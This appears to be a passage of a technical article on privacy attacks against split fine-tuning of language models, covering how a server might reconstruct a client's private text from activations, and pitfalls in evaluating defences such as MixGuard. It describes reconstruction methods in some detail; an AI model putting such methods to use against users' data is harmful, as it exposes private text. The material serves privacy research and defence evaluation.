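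The online attacker stopped training before private fine-tuning began, but a stronger one could continue. By default, the client updates its calibration network after every fine-tuning step, again using public text. A server could use the new pairs to keep its inverse model up to date as the client's layers change.

The cancel strategy is also weaker than its name suggests. In the example, adding the two messages gives 12h + 10u, which cancels nothing. The right combination does exist, though:

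3(5h + 4u) − 2(7h + 6u) = h

The same is true with three messages, whatever the secret weights are. An attacker with the client's parameters could guess the first token, compute its activation and check whether any weighted sum of the three messages reproduces it. For Qwen3-1.7B, three weights would have to fit 2,048 numbers, so wrong tokens should usually fail the check. After finding a match, the attacker could move on to the next token.

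The server in Chen and colleagues' threat model doesn't have the fine-tuned client layers, but early in training, the public weights those layers started from may be close enough to use instead. The check might also find the other two texts, which the attacker would have to tell apart from the private one. Chen and colleagues did not test whether this attack works against MixGuard.

### Telling a failed attack from a working defence

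BiSR, one of the fixed attacks used to test MixGuard, combines a trained inverse network with a search that matches gradients. On CoLA with Qwen3-1.7B, it reached a ROUGE-L of 0.092 against MixGuard and only 0.116 with no defence, so the low score is almost no evidence that MixGuard works. The poor result probably reflects the set-up rather than a limit of the method, because Politis and Pappas recovered 93 per cent of tokens from an undefended GPT-2 with an adapted version of BiSR.

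The scoring rule in LLM-Attack Suite lets a defence pass only if the same kind of attack, run on the undefended model, has beaten guessing the most common token in the attacker's own text. One attack recovered 64.9 per cent of tokens from computer code and 63.3 per cent from Wikipedia. The guess scored 20.3 per cent on code and 2.6 per cent on Wikipedia, so the attack had extracted more from the Wikipedia activations despite its lower score there.

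Under this rule, an attack on the undefended model could qualify even if it was no better than guessing. The attack has to beat the guess by only one point, but the rule adds a margin for sampling error to each score, and in tests with 768 tokens this margin was between 2.3 and 3.9 points. Politis and Pappas therefore advise evaluators to check the attack's actual recovery as well.

In November 2026, Politis and Pappas re-examined four of their own test campaigns on split language models to separate faulty measurements from faulty defences. They chose the cases already knowing the outcomes, so the counts don't indicate how common such errors are elsewhere, but the cases illustrate different ways a reassuring result can arise.

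In one campaign, an indexing error paired each activation with the next token instead of the current one. For the text "the cat sat", the test measured whether an attacker could recover "cat" from the activation of "the". A low score would have shown that the next word was hard to predict, even if the attacker could easily recover "the". Politis and Pappas classify such a result as invalid. An evaluator can catch the error by running the test on the raw embeddings, from which the attacker should recover the current token perfectly.

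Another campaign tested only part of what the server received. The client had added decoy rows to hide which activations came from real text, and an attack on the activations alone stayed within the permitted limit. But the client also sent the server gradients, which were zero for every decoy. The server could use them to separate real rows from decoys in all 4,096 frames of each run, though this did not reveal the words themselves. An adaptive test requires listing what the server can see, which would have shown that the gradients needed testing too.

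Averaging can also hide leakage. In a related test, the client rotated its activations with a secret matrix, and an eavesdropper recovered 3.7 per cent of tokens across three sessions combined, but 5.7 per cent in the worst session. The average understates the leakage for a user whose data was in that session, so an evaluator should report the worst session too. Neither figure applies to the server, which holds the matrix so that it can undo the rotation.

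A defence can also stop an attack by destroying information the model needs. Politis and Pappas tested a fixed random projection that reduced each activation from 768 numbers to 64. An attacker who didn't know about it recovered less than 1 per cent of tokens, compared with about 81 per cent without a defence. But the model learned very little, with its training loss staying at 7.4 or more instead of falling to 4.4. In separate tests of other compressors, which reduced activations to between 64 and 256 numbers, attackers who knew the compressor recovered between 19 and 69 per cent of tokens on average, depending on the split point.

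In the decoy campaign, the attack's low score is real evidence for the defence, because the attack had worked on the same task before the defence was added and the model remained useful afterwards. The attack had separated every row, but its agreement fell to 40 per cent, exactly the level of chance, after the client clipped its gradients and added noise. These changes raised the model's loss by only about 0.01. Politis and Pappas did not test attacks that combine gradients from several steps, so the result covers only the attack they ran.

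A leak found by a working attack remains a valid finding even if other attacks fail their control tests. In a third campaign, only four of the 24 required attacks passed their control tests, but those four found leaks in 13 of the 19 configurations. Repairing the other 20 attacks could reveal more leaks but couldn't overturn those findings. Whether the remaining six configurations leaked was unresolved, but all six failed the requirements for accuracy or for useful learning on the server.

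The fourth campaign tested seven configurations that used noise or rounding. Politis and Pappas labelled privacy in three of them "undetermined" because some control tests narrowly failed, but other attacks that passed their controls found leaks in all seven. One of these attacks guessed the class of the next byte of text and beat the control by 0.097 to 0.112, about five times the permitted 0.02. Someone reading only the overall labels could easily mistake the three undetermined configurations for possible successes.
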